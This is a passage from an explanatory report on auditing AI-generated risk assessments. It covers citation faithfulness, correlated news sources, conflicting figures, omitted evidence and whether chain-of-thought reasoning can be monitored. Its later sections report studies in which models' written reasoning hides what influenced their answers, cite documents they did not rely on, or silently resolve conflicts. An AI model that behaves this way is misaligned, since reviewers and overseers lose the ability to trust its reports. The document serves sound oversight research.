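The model used as a judge in this experiment has been checked better than most. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts, and their labels agreed with those verdicts about as well as with each other. But the same model also searched for the missing passages, so if it was too lenient, that would have raised the figures in the last column too.

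Both this test and Onweller's included GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues found that 75.6 per cent of its claims were fully supported, while 48 per cent of its citations passed in Onweller's test. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but Zhang and colleagues clearly made the task easier by giving the models a few relevant sections instead of the open web. An organisation that buys a tool because of a score like 75.6 per cent should ask what kind of sources the model was given in the test.

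### The right number for the wrong thing

Numbers seem ideal for a mechanical check because a script can confirm that every figure in a report occurs in the source. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, used this check in a system for industrial sensors. Conventional software decided why a reading had gone wrong, and a small language model explained the decision to the operator. The explanation had to satisfy six rules, one of which required every number in it to occur in the evidence.

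Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed, and the other four had a formatting error. Klymenko then read 50 of those that passed and rated 46 as faithful to the evidence. Two of the 50 gave 40 seconds as the time a sensor had been stuck, but in the evidence it was the time between the first warning and the software's decision. Klymenko noted this mistake but did not count it among the four unfaithful explanations, so 46 is probably too high.

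The Birmingham report's misplaced figure of 5,000 police officers would have passed the same check. To catch this kind of error, the record has to include what each number measures, for whom and when, and someone has to compare those details with the sentence in the report.

The gate also can't correct errors in its evidence. In 26 of the 260 incidents that Klymenko used, the conventional software had chosen the wrong cause. Every explanation that passed for those incidents repeated the wrong cause, as the rules required.

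### Answers with a certificate

A more ambitious approach is to compute the answer from the evidence, which links the two before anyone writes a sentence. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, built a system of this kind to see what outsiders can infer about a company from its public record. The system extracts facts into rows, each recording the value, whom it concerns, whether the source presents it as true, false or planned, and the source's exact words. A fixed rule then calculates an answer from particular rows. A certificate lists those rows and the rule, so anyone can rerun the calculation and get the same answer.

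Al Ameen compared it with four language models on 128 questions about each of sixteen invented companies, covering matters such as headcount, suppliers and pending deals. The models read each company's whole record and had to support their answers with exact quotations. The certified answers were right in 42 of the 45 cases that the automatic scoring could settle, or 93 per cent. The models' answers with exact quotations were right 49 to 73 per cent of the time.

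Even the models' correct answers often had poor evidence. In a blind audit of correct answers that included exact quotations, the cited evidence established the answer in 65 per cent of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3 per cent for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the questions, such as whether the company was about to be acquired, had the answer "no". Companies rarely announce that they are not being acquired, so a model could guess "no" correctly and cite a genuine but irrelevant sentence about last year's accounts.

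The system certified only 54 of 2,048 possible answers. When Al Ameen added articles in ordinary prose that stated many of the answers, the language models found far more of them, and Gemini's evidence then established 90 per cent of its correct answers. The companies were synthetic, and Al Ameen had used them repeatedly while developing the system, so the 93 per cent figure may not carry over to real companies.

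A certificate can also be valid for a wrong answer. An early version of the system certified 400 as the company's headcount, based on a statement that "around 400 of the team" would receive new salary letters. The true figure was 450. In a trial on real documents about Apple, the system certified that Apple's main competitor was Apple. Mistakes like these are easy to trace, whereas a wrong sentence from a language model can't be traced to a rule that someone could fix. The headcount certificate pointed to a single rule, and six errors disappeared once Al Ameen restricted that rule to company-wide totals.

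Certified answers seem well worth the effort for an organisation that tracks the same few indicators at hundreds of suppliers. But they would leave most of the report blank if the question were open-ended and the company unfamiliar.

### Citations attached after the fact

A cited document can support a claim without being its source. For example, a model may have learned during training that a valve supplier's auditor resigned. It writes the claim from memory, then searches the forty documents it was given for one that supports it. The reviewer opens that document, finds the resignation and accepts the citation. The citation is still unfaithful, because the model didn't get the claim from that document.

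Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalisation" for citing a document that did not influence the statement it is cited for. They define a faithful citation as one that points to a document the model retrieved, which both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for references afterwards, so their citations fail the causal requirement.

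The researchers looked for the problem in a system that cites as it writes, Cohere's Command R+, which was trained to give cited answers. They took short phrases from its answers, pasted them into other documents and asked the same questions again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" adds no information, so the model shouldn't cite a document for containing it. The model still cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when the document was a random one, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had previously cited it for something else.

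The raw 55 per cent figure is very weak evidence about the effect of planting a phrase, because a model that has already cited a document for one statement will probably cite it again whether or not anyone adds a phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, identified this problem by adding a control. When they ran their own version without the added words, the model again cited every document it had already cited.

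The control rate was zero for relevant documents that the model hadn't cited, so the planted words caused the change in those cases. They moved the citation for 2.9 to 14.8 per cent of claims, depending on the set of questions. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an old Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the article about Ledger was still available.

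They also tested three search agents that developers had trained by rewarding correct answers. These agents were no better than the model they started from, which makes sense because the reward didn't depend on citing the right document.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what makes a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, add a citation. They ran it on a question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied intermediate values from one run into the other, and checked whether a citation became more likely. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of its own answer had less influence than they expected. They conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with producing the answer.

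Khan and Bhuyan used models with 7 billion parameters, also small by current standards, and Command R+ dates from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 could have quite different rates.

Van Dort and Heuss argue that an audit must cover the computation behind the final output as well as the output itself. That requirement is too strict for a single factual claim. Human analysts often know a fact before they look up a reference for it, and readers accept this if the reference is good.

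An unfaithful citation does more harm when the reviewer relies on it to judge the whole assessment. A model that searches for a document to support a conclusion it has already reached may omit evidence against that conclusion, such as the bank's agreement to refinance the supplier. The reviewer may also expect the conclusion to change if a cited source turns out to be false. But if the model rated the supplier from memory, the rating may stay the same even after the newspaper retracts its story about the auditor. The reviewer could discover this only by rerunning the workflow without the story.

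## Checking how sources were combined into a conclusion

A report can have a sound citation for every claim and still reach the wrong conclusion. Say the valve report rates failure within a year as likely, and a reviewer has confirmed that each cited source supports its claim. The conclusion could still be wrong for any of these reasons:

- Three newspapers reported that the supplier had missed a loan payment, but all three took the story from one news agency.
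- Two filings gave different figures for the supplier's cash, and the model used the lower one without mentioning the other.
- The model gave an anonymous post on a trade forum as much weight as the audited accounts.
- The workflow discarded the document in which a bank agreed to refinance the supplier.

A reviewer who checks claims one at a time will miss all four. To find them, the reviewer has to compare the sources with one another and look at what the workflow left out.

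### Three reports, or one report three times

Bayes' rule shows how much corroboration should raise a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 5 per cent equals odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the risk is real than if it isn't. Suppose 5 per cent of comparable suppliers fail in a year, and a report of a missed payment is four times more likely for a supplier that is about to fail than for one that isn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds of failure by four.

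| Evidence | Odds of failure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One report, or three copies of it | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Three independent reports | 64 to 19 | 77% |

On ODNI's scale for analysts, 77 per cent counts as "likely" and 17 per cent falls far below that range. The report would list three links in both cases. Nobody will know the starting probability or the ratio exactly, so a reviewer should also try other plausible values for both.

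Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the reports don't share a source of error. Two journalists who rely on the same angry creditor will make the same mistake if the creditor is wrong, even if they have never met.

Many sources fall between copies and independent reports. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites an older formula for such cases, in which *k* sources carry as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, three reports count as one and a half, which would put the valve supplier's probability of failure at about 30 per cent. The formula assumes numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, so it is only a rough guide for news stories.

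*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9 per cent of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the matching articles. In a check of 150 matched pairs, 52 were news agency stories, 40 were content shared between newspapers with the same owner, and 27 were false matches caused by text such as login pages.

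### Whether language models discount copies

Metales and colleagues also showed four models false claims about invented people, so that the models could judge the claims only from the reports they were given. Microsoft's small model phi4 accepted 21 per cent of the claims after one report and 90 per cent after three identical copies from different outlets. Llama 3.2's acceptance rate rose from 6 to 71 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93 per cent after a single report, so the copies could add little.

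Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with identical copies, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording. This is a serious weakness because anyone can have a story reworded in seconds.

Telling the models about the copying didn't reliably fix the problem. When the researchers added a note that all three reports were reprints of one story, the answers from phi4 and Llama barely changed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones. Gemini had accepted 64 per cent of the false claims after a single report without a note, so counting the three reprints as one report should have brought it back to roughly that rate. It seems to have treated the note as a general warning instead.

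These models are old, and the strongest recent ones can do the arithmetic if they have the right information. Shao and colleagues wrote 2,976 artificial cases, each with six reports from two sources. They told the models how reliable the reports were and how much reports from the same source tended to share errors, so each case had an exact answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of it almost every time. Both models matched the exact answer in all 998 cases of a subset, but when the researchers withheld the exact figures and described the dependence in words, Claude matched it in only 319 of those cases and GPT in 435.

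Shao and colleagues also tested the popular remedy of telling the model to count each source once. This made both models less accurate when reports from the same source had independent errors, because each extra report added information, but it helped the smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, when the reports were complete copies. Giving the same instruction in every case is therefore a poor substitute for finding out how the reports are related.

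A model that can identify two reports as sharing an origin may still count them as independent evidence. Medical researchers often publish several papers from one clinical trial. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, asked GPT-5.5 which of two new papers came from a separate trial. It was right in all ten attempts for each of three medical claims. When asked separately to combine the evidence, it marked the second paper from the original trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each claim. For two later claims, an instruction to group papers by trial cut this error from four attempts in five to none, and the model still gave credit to the separate trial. The test was small, but the instruction is easy to add.

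Newer models are not always more sensitive to whether evidence is independent. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured how much the choices of 13 models changed when the evidence became independent. The change was 70 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and less than one point for GPT-6 Sol, which instead followed whichever source had the better track record.

### How a reviewer establishes independence

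A list of links shows where each report appeared. To judge independence, the reviewer has to know where its information came from.

For each claim that matters to the conclusion, the reviewer should trace every report to the person or document that first provided the information. Agency credits, identical quotations and common ownership suggest a shared origin. Shared reference numbers are better evidence, since two articles that cite the same court case number are about one lawsuit, and two papers with the same trial registration number come from one trial. The reviewer can then check whether each later report adds information, such as a new interview with the supplier's former finance director, or only rewrites the agency's story.

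The workflow should record the result in a format like the evidence ledger in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for forecasting models. Each entry gives a fact, its date, and the outcomes that fact makes more or less likely. A note can add, for example, that three articles cite the same press release. The model adds new entries and marks old ones as superseded instead of deleting them.

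Software can do part of the tracing. A text-matching program used by Metales and colleagues caught 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. The researchers then measured what share of the names, numbers and quotations in a later article was new. This method caught 91 per cent of rewrites by the language model phi4 and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17 per cent of articles that journalists had based on the same source as another article, because journalists usually add details of their own.

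Removing the copies that software can find still helps. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues gave each model only one report from every group of copies. The share of copied lies that the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points. Removing copies does not help when two outlets agree to publish the same false story without copying each other.

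### Conflicts that disappear before the final report

If two filings give different figures for a supplier's cash, the report should include both and explain why the author relied on one over the other. There may be a good reason, such as a later correction, but a reviewer can't judge it if the report gives only one figure.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, tested whether models report conflicts between documents. In each of 11 tasks, a model read a company's documents and wrote a report on warning signs. The researchers planted 73 conflicts across the tasks by changing a number in some documents but not others. They compared an agent working alone with an orchestrator that could send other agents to read the documents.

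| Arrangement | Agents read both figures | Final report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Orchestrator may delegate | 62.8% | 24.2% |
| Orchestrator must delegate all reading | 68.7% | 13.2% |

Compulsory delegation led to more reading but fewer warnings. Most of the loss happened when the agents reported back. They had read both figures in 301 cases but passed both on in only 106. That makes sense, because a revenue figure looks normal to an agent that hasn't read the document containing the other one. When both figures reached the orchestrator, it flagged 72 per cent of the conflicts if one agent had supplied both and 17 per cent if they came from different agents.

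The three models in this test were not their makers' strongest, and the instructions didn't specifically ask them to look for inconsistent numbers. A workflow that asks for this might perform much better. It could also have every agent enter key figures in a shared table, with the company, period, value and source, so that a short script can find any item with conflicting values. The organisation should keep the agents' notes, because the final report won't show which figures the agents dropped.

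Agents often resolve a conflict between sources without mentioning it. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examined conflicts between an agent's memory and its written procedures, and found that agents did not mention the conflict in 89 per cent of 1,383 runs. An instruction on how to resolve such conflicts made one model less likely to mention them, so a workflow should ask agents to report conflicts as well as resolve them.

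Merging sources can hide a disagreement as effectively as choosing between them. The Birmingham police did this when they combined several sources on the fans' military links into one statement of fact.

### Weak evidence given too much weight

The likelihood ratio also helps in judging weak evidence. Suppose creditors have sued 60 per cent of suppliers that later fail and 40 per cent of those that survive. The ratio is then 1.5, and a lawsuit raises the probability of failure only from 5 to 7 per cent. The lawsuit is weak evidence because healthy suppliers are often sued too, however alarming a report makes it sound.

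Language models can give far too much weight to a source that simply states an answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) is a set of 100 research tasks. In one, an agent has to use certificates and delivery records to work out which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The correct answer is Brindle Components. The researchers then added one short trade-publication review that named a different company, Orison Fabrication. They added a similar false document to each of the other tasks and changed nothing else.

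With a false document among the sources, Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 96 to 26 per cent, and GPT-5.4's from 82 to 16 per cent. The agents had often found the correct records too, but accepted the false document without checking it against them. General instructions to verify the answer reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Both models are several generations old, so current ones may do better, but someone may still write a source to mislead the model that reads it.

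A model's expectations can make this worse. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already treated as plausible. A model that associates a supplier's country with bankruptcies might therefore accept a rumour of that supplier's bankruptcy too readily.

A model can also overstate what good evidence supports. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a check for conclusions drawn from sources that agree. The reviewer lists the main conditions in the sources and looks for any that the conclusion omits. Typical errors are treating a regional fact as global and stating a conditional claim as unconditional. The check also covers the opposite error of adding doubt that the evidence doesn't justify.

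Reviewers can weigh evidence more easily if the report keeps different types separate. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for loans. The prototype shows the reviewer a statistical model's estimate of the chance of default and the factors behind it, relevant sections of the lending policy, and figures from a loan database. A summary combines these but labels each one, so the reviewer can tell a statistical prediction from a policy statement or generated text.

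The separation matters because the prediction deserves only modest weight. In the statistical model's final test, 26 per cent of the loans it flagged defaulted, compared with 16 per cent of all loans tested. Tiwari tested the other parts on small sets of examples, and they mostly worked. The search tool, for instance, ranked the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions. But he checked the combined output for only one applicant and did not test whether it helps reviewers make better decisions.

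### Writing the conclusion as an argument

Ordinary prose can make it hard to tell which claims a conclusion depends on. Structured argument sets out the claims as a graph, in which each point is a statement and each link shows that one statement supports or attacks another. A program then applies a fixed rule to decide which arguments to accept. Under one common rule, the program accepts an argument if it has rejected all the arguments that attack it, and rejects an argument if it has accepted at least one attacker. All other arguments stay undecided.

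For example, the valve report might argue that the supplier is short of cash because two creditors have sued it, and that it will therefore probably fail. The program accepts this argument at first because nothing attacks it. A reviewer then adds the bank's agreement to refinance the supplier, which attacks the step from a cash shortage to failure, and the program rejects the argument. If somebody shows that the agreement lapsed in May, the reviewer's objection fails and the program accepts the original argument again.

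*The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2026) applies this idea to risk assessments written by several AI agents. It proposes judging AI agents as people judge colleagues, by the arguments they give. The agents follow the Structured What-If Technique, a common industrial method for working out what might go wrong. A coordinator directs a panel of expert agents, usually five to eight, each with a creative side that proposes ideas and a critical side that filters them. One language model then extracts the statements from the report they write together, and a smaller model classifies whether each statement supports another, attacks it or does neither. Users can add a list of known facts, and the system shows which statements those facts attack.

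Cakar and Kristensson measured the two language steps with F1 scores, which account for both missed items and false finds and have a maximum of 1. The extraction step scored 0.94 on student essays, and the model that labels the links scored about 0.79 on short argumentative texts. When the labelling model reported an attack, it was right 89 per cent of the time, but it missed about 30 per cent of actual attacks. Missed attacks are more worrying than false ones because they make a conclusion in the graph look better supported than it is. Neither test used risk assessments, which are longer and more technical.

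The graph of Cakar and Kristensson's sample risk assessment had one attacking link for every twelve supporting links, even though they had told the agents to disagree where their expertise justified it. A graph of a 2008 US presidential debate had one for every four. The system can evidently detect more disagreement when there is more to find, so the agents may simply have built on one another's text. They also tested the fact check with facts they had picked to contradict particular statements. The system found the contradictions, but Cakar and Kristensson did not measure how often it raises false alarms or compare its assessments with those of human experts.

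Language models in that system decide what the arguments are and how they relate. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. A user describes a fact or rule in plain English, and the model translates it into a formal statement, which the user must approve before it takes effect. A conventional program then works out every argument and attack, and always gets the same result from the same statements.

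Their main example is a court case about who owned a baseball, with 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules. Under one rule, if a man testified that he had full control of the ball, he normally did. Under another, his testimony doesn't count by itself if it was inconsistent. The second rule challenges the step from testimony to control without disputing that he testified. A reviewer of the valve report could likewise accept that the auditor resigned but show that the resignation was part of a routine rotation. Users can also switch off an assumption to see which conclusions would change.

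The language model also answers questions about the case, and the software checks every quotation in its answers against the documents. Bowers and colleagues make a language model available only if it passes every test case every time they run the tests. They do not report testing whether users notice a bad translation before approving it, which is probably the weakest point in the design.

People can build a graph to fit a conclusion they have already reached. This is a real danger with Cakar and Kristensson's system, which extracts its graph from a finished report. With ABDA-NL, an author could keep adjusting the rules until the program gives the desired answer. A reviewer can still use the graph to check the logic and point to the exact step that fails, which is much harder with four pages of prose, but the graph doesn't show how the model actually reached its conclusion.

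These graphs also don't replace calculating how much corroboration strengthens a conclusion. Under the rule described above, an argument supported by three sources is no more acceptable than an argument supported by one. A reviewer can add the refinancing agreement to the graph only if somebody has found it.

### Evidence that the workflow left out

Omission is the hardest of these faults to detect because the report contains nothing about the omitted material to check. An auditor needs different records to tell whether the workflow failed to find a document, found it and discarded it, or read it and left it out of the report.

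A search log helps a reviewer identify gaps in the search that may have caused the workflow to miss documents. It should list every query, with its date, the tool used and the results returned. The reviewer can then see, for instance, that the workflow searched for the supplier's name with "bankruptcy" and "lawsuit" but never with "loan" or "investment", or that it searched only in English.

The workflow needs to list every document it discards, with a reason for each. In the valve example, the workflow discarded 260 of 300 documents. Reading a random sample of 50 of these would give a reviewer a fair idea of how well the filter works overall, but the sample would have only a 19 per cent chance of including the refinancing document. The reviewer should therefore also search the discarded documents for words likely to appear in evidence against the conclusion, such as "refinance".

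*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes a statistical check for biased selection. The workflow logs how likely the agent was to select each document that its searches returned. Software predicts which conclusion each document supports, then uses the logged probabilities to estimate the balance of evidence across all the documents returned. If that evidence is evenly balanced but nearly all the documents behind the report point to failure, the reviewer should find out why. When the researchers ranked the documents in opposing ways, this estimate changed 39.4 per cent less than a simple average of the documents the agent had read. The method needs probabilities that a commercial search tool may not provide, and it can't account for documents that no search returned.

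Documents that the workflow read but didn't use are easier to find, provided that its notes were saved. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) gives an example from research on ageing mice. The original text described two relevant studies that the search had found. The researchers altered it to omit both and say that the search had mostly returned other material. The altered version sounds suitably cautious, and a reader could detect the omission only by comparing the text with the search results.

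The best check for omissions is a second search by someone who hasn't seen the first report. That person should use different tools and be told explicitly to look for evidence against the conclusion. The overlap between the two searches also gives a rough estimate of how many documents both missed. If the first finds 40 relevant documents and the second finds 30, with 24 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24, or 50. Together they find 46 different documents, so about four are still missing.

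That calculation assumes the searches are independent, which is the same problem as with the three newspapers. Two searches using the same index and similar queries will tend to miss the same documents, and the estimate will be too low. Neither search will find a loan offer that the bank and the supplier have kept private, so the manufacturer should also ask the supplier.

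## Whether the model's reasoning can be inspected

A reviewer of the valve report could have every source on file, including the 260 documents that the workflow discarded, and still not see how the model got from them to "likely". Some critics argue that nobody can audit a language model's conclusions, because a reviewer would have to know the reasons that produced them and nobody can know a language model's reasons.

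The conclusion of this argument from opacity follows if both premises are true, but either premise may be false. An audit may not need the model's real reasons, or those reasons may be accessible.

### Whether an audit needs the real reasons

Anyone can check that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying the two numbers, no matter how someone found them. A reader can check a mathematical proof from its lines alone, because each line has to follow from earlier ones. Similarly, a reviewer who can check a claim in the valve report against its sources doesn't need to know how the claim was produced.

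New information, such as a bank's agreement to refinance a supplier, can overturn a judgement of risk, whereas it cannot overturn a valid proof. The judgement also depends on how much weight each item gets, so two careful analysts could read the same forty documents and put the supplier's chance of failure at 30 and 60 per cent. A tidy justification can hide these choices by presenting only the evidence that fits and making the weighting look obvious.

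A score alone gives a reviewer even less to check. Barot (2024) points out in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, a review for the French data protection regulator, that judging whether a score is right would usually mean redoing the inference behind it. Asking the system for a justification can make the reviewer's judgment worse. Barot describes a study in which a model often chose the right diagnosis but misread the medical images, so a doctor who checked its reasoning might have rejected a correct answer.

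A reviewer who has the saved documents can audit the model's rating without knowing the reasons for it. They can assess the documents before looking at the rating, then compare it with their own conclusion. This takes a lot of work, and the model's real reasons would still be very useful. If the reviewer knew that the rating was based mainly on the supplier's country, they could discount it at once.

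### When the model writes down its method

Sometimes a reviewer can read the procedure behind a conclusion. If a model writes a program that scores suppliers, the program produces the scores, so a reviewer can read it to see how they were calculated, even if the model describes it inaccurately.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) compared such programs with their accompanying explanations. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. All the tasks contained the same trap. In the child-welfare task, hotline workers want to know how likely it is that someone will report a child again if the agency does not step in. But the records include some children who did well because the agency helped them. A program that learns from all the records may rate similar children as safer than they would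 be without help. A manufacturer would have the same problem if it had paid its weakest suppliers early to keep them in business and then studied which suppliers survived.

One solution is to learn only from cases in which nobody intervened:

E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0]

Here *Y*(0) is the outcome without intervention, *Y* is the recorded outcome, *X* stands for the recorded facts about the case, and *T* is 0 if nobody intervened. The main assumption behind the equation is that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision to intervene was unrelated to how the case would have gone without intervention. This assumption fails if hotline workers acted on something alarming in a caller's voice that wasn't recorded in the database.

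Zhang and Coston first gave the models no guidance about the trap. These are the results for the five newest, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1:

| Task | Explanation mentions the problem | Code handles the problem | Mentioned but not handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 80% | 23% | 57% |
| Healthcare | 42% | 2% | 40% |
| Employment | 81% | 78% | 14% |

In 86 of the child-welfare responses, more than half, a reviewer who read only the explanation would have found the right concern and might have assumed that the code dealt with it. However, 63 of those 86 responses included a warning that the code did not estimate risk without intervention. Only 5 of the 450 responses across the three tasks made a misleading claim about what the code estimated.

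The models were much worse at disclosing assumptions. When Zhang and Coston told them to use only the cases without intervention, nearly all the code was right. But only 95 of 450 responses from the newest models, and 13 of 534 from the older ones, named at least one assumption the method needs. A model can therefore describe its method correctly but leave out the assumptions a reviewer would most want to challenge. A workflow should include a separate request for them.

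A language model did the scoring in this study. It agreed closely with a human on whether the code was right, but less closely on some questions about explanations, so the figures for the code are more reliable.

For many risk reports, the model reads the documents and writes "likely" without using a program like this. The closest thing to a readable procedure is the reasoning it writes before answering.

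### Planting a hint

A model's written reasoning often looks like someone thinking aloud, and many researchers treat it that way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. It found that 217 of them used a method or safety argument that would fail if the written reasoning didn't reflect the model's actual computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

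Researchers usually test the faithfulness of a model's reasoning by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an extra line in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch. The score is the share of these switches in which the written reasoning mentions the hint, often corrected for answers that would have changed anyway.

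Anthropic ran this test in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. The rest of the time, the models' written reasoning gave other grounds for an answer that the hint had probably caused.

A high score would not prove that the written reasoning is complete, because a model could mention the hint and leave out some other influence. Researchers therefore also delete or change a step in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In one example, a model explained that the square root of 144 is 12 because 12 times 12 is 144. It still answered 12 after the researchers deleted that step, so the step had little effect. This test can also mislead, because a model may have several routes to the same answer, and an edited text may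 be so unlike anything the model would write that its response is weak evidence of how it normally reasons.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions with no hints added. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some of the reasoning that hint tests count as unfaithful is only incomplete. This is a fair defence of the text as a description of the computation, but it is less help to an auditor, who may need the missing part.

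### Tasks that need written reasoning

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, objected that the hints in Anthropic's test were too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in its written reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025, reports results from tests with harder hints.

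METR gave three models mathematics problems that they couldn't solve unaided, with whole-number answers that they were unlikely to guess. The prompts also contained 131 kinds of clue. Some were trivial, while others took several steps to work out. In one, an email exchange contained a riddle, and the answer to the problem was the riddle's solution plus four. If a model got the problem right, it must have used the clue.

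In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which that reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out.

This result depends on METR's definition of faithfulness, which is looser than Anthropic's. In an example that METR made up, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This is unfaithful under Anthropic's definition because the text gives a false source for the numbers, but faithful under METR's because every step of the calculation is there. When METR applied the stricter definition, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

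A risk report with correct calculations fails an auditor's most basic check if it misstates where its figures came from.

METR also built a detector, a language model that read the problem and the written reasoning without seeing the clue. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. False alarms would still be a problem if hidden influences were rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so only about one flag in five would be right.

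### Small details that change a rating

A model may need to write out its reasoning for some parts of a risk rating, such as comparing a debt with the cash available to pay it. But an anxious phrase in the user's request can affect the rating without any written reasoning.

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested whether the written reasoning of seven models showed what had influenced their answers. They added irrelevant details to ordinary requests, such as a patient mentioning that Mercury was in retrograde or a poet being vegan. Where the detail changed the model's answer, another language model read the reasoning and judged whether the detail had played a part. They told this second model which detail to look for, information a real reviewer wouldn't have.

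Duzan and Stickland then repeated the test with an added instruction to focus on what mattered, such as practical factors or the essay's substance.

| Task | Influence visible in the text | With the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice between two options | 16% | 5% |
| Rating a medical case from 1 to 10 | 42% | 5% |
| Rating a job applicant from 1 to 10 | 46% | 9% |
| Rating an essay from 1 to 10 | 83% | 69% |
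| Choosing a software library | 93% | 57% |

(For the ratings, the percentages are shares of the details that reliably moved the score. For the choices, they are shares of the answers that changed.)

The last column should worry anyone who writes sensible-sounding instructions for a risk workflow, such as "Focus on the financial evidence and ignore irrelevant context." In the everyday choices, a similar instruction barely reduced how often the detail changed the answer, but it made the reasoning look more objective by removing most signs of the detail's influence from the text.

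The results also partly support METR. In some of the everyday choices, Duzan and Stickland split the irrelevant fact into a chain, so the model had to connect several companies to learn that one airline was linked to underpaid staff. The influence was visible in 51 per cent of changed answers, compared with 12 per cent when the same facts were stated simply. Written reasoning became necessary at 15 links for the two strongest Claude models and at six for the others. Stronger models may therefore be able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

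The seven models are older than the best current ones, and for the Claude models the judge had only a summary of the reasoning. The judge also disagreed with human readers in about 12 per cent of the cases they checked. The gap between tasks remains despite these limits. How much the text reveals about the model's reasoning depends heavily on the task, so an organisation can't rely on a faithfulness score from a different kind of task.

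Written reasoning can also obscure how a model treated a document. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models failed to represent a source faithfully when asked to. GPT-4o's reasoning most often discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure from the task. Claude Sonnet's tended to contain a responsible-looking safety assessment that was not part of the task. Only a reader who had the original instruction could have noticed the substitution, so a workflow's records should include every prompt alongside the reasoning.

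### Newer models

By 2025, Anthropic's safety documents described hint tests as less useful because its newer models had largely stopped following hints. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the tests on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, and found all of them still followed hints. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones, especially when the hint was wrong.

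All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a hint that pointed to a wrong answer than one that pointed to the right answer. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after Redwood removed questions that the models sometimes got right unaided. This may be because a model can find a genuine argument for a correct answer and present that instead of mentioning the hint. If so, written reasoning will be least revealing when the conclusion is easy to defend. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned those hints.

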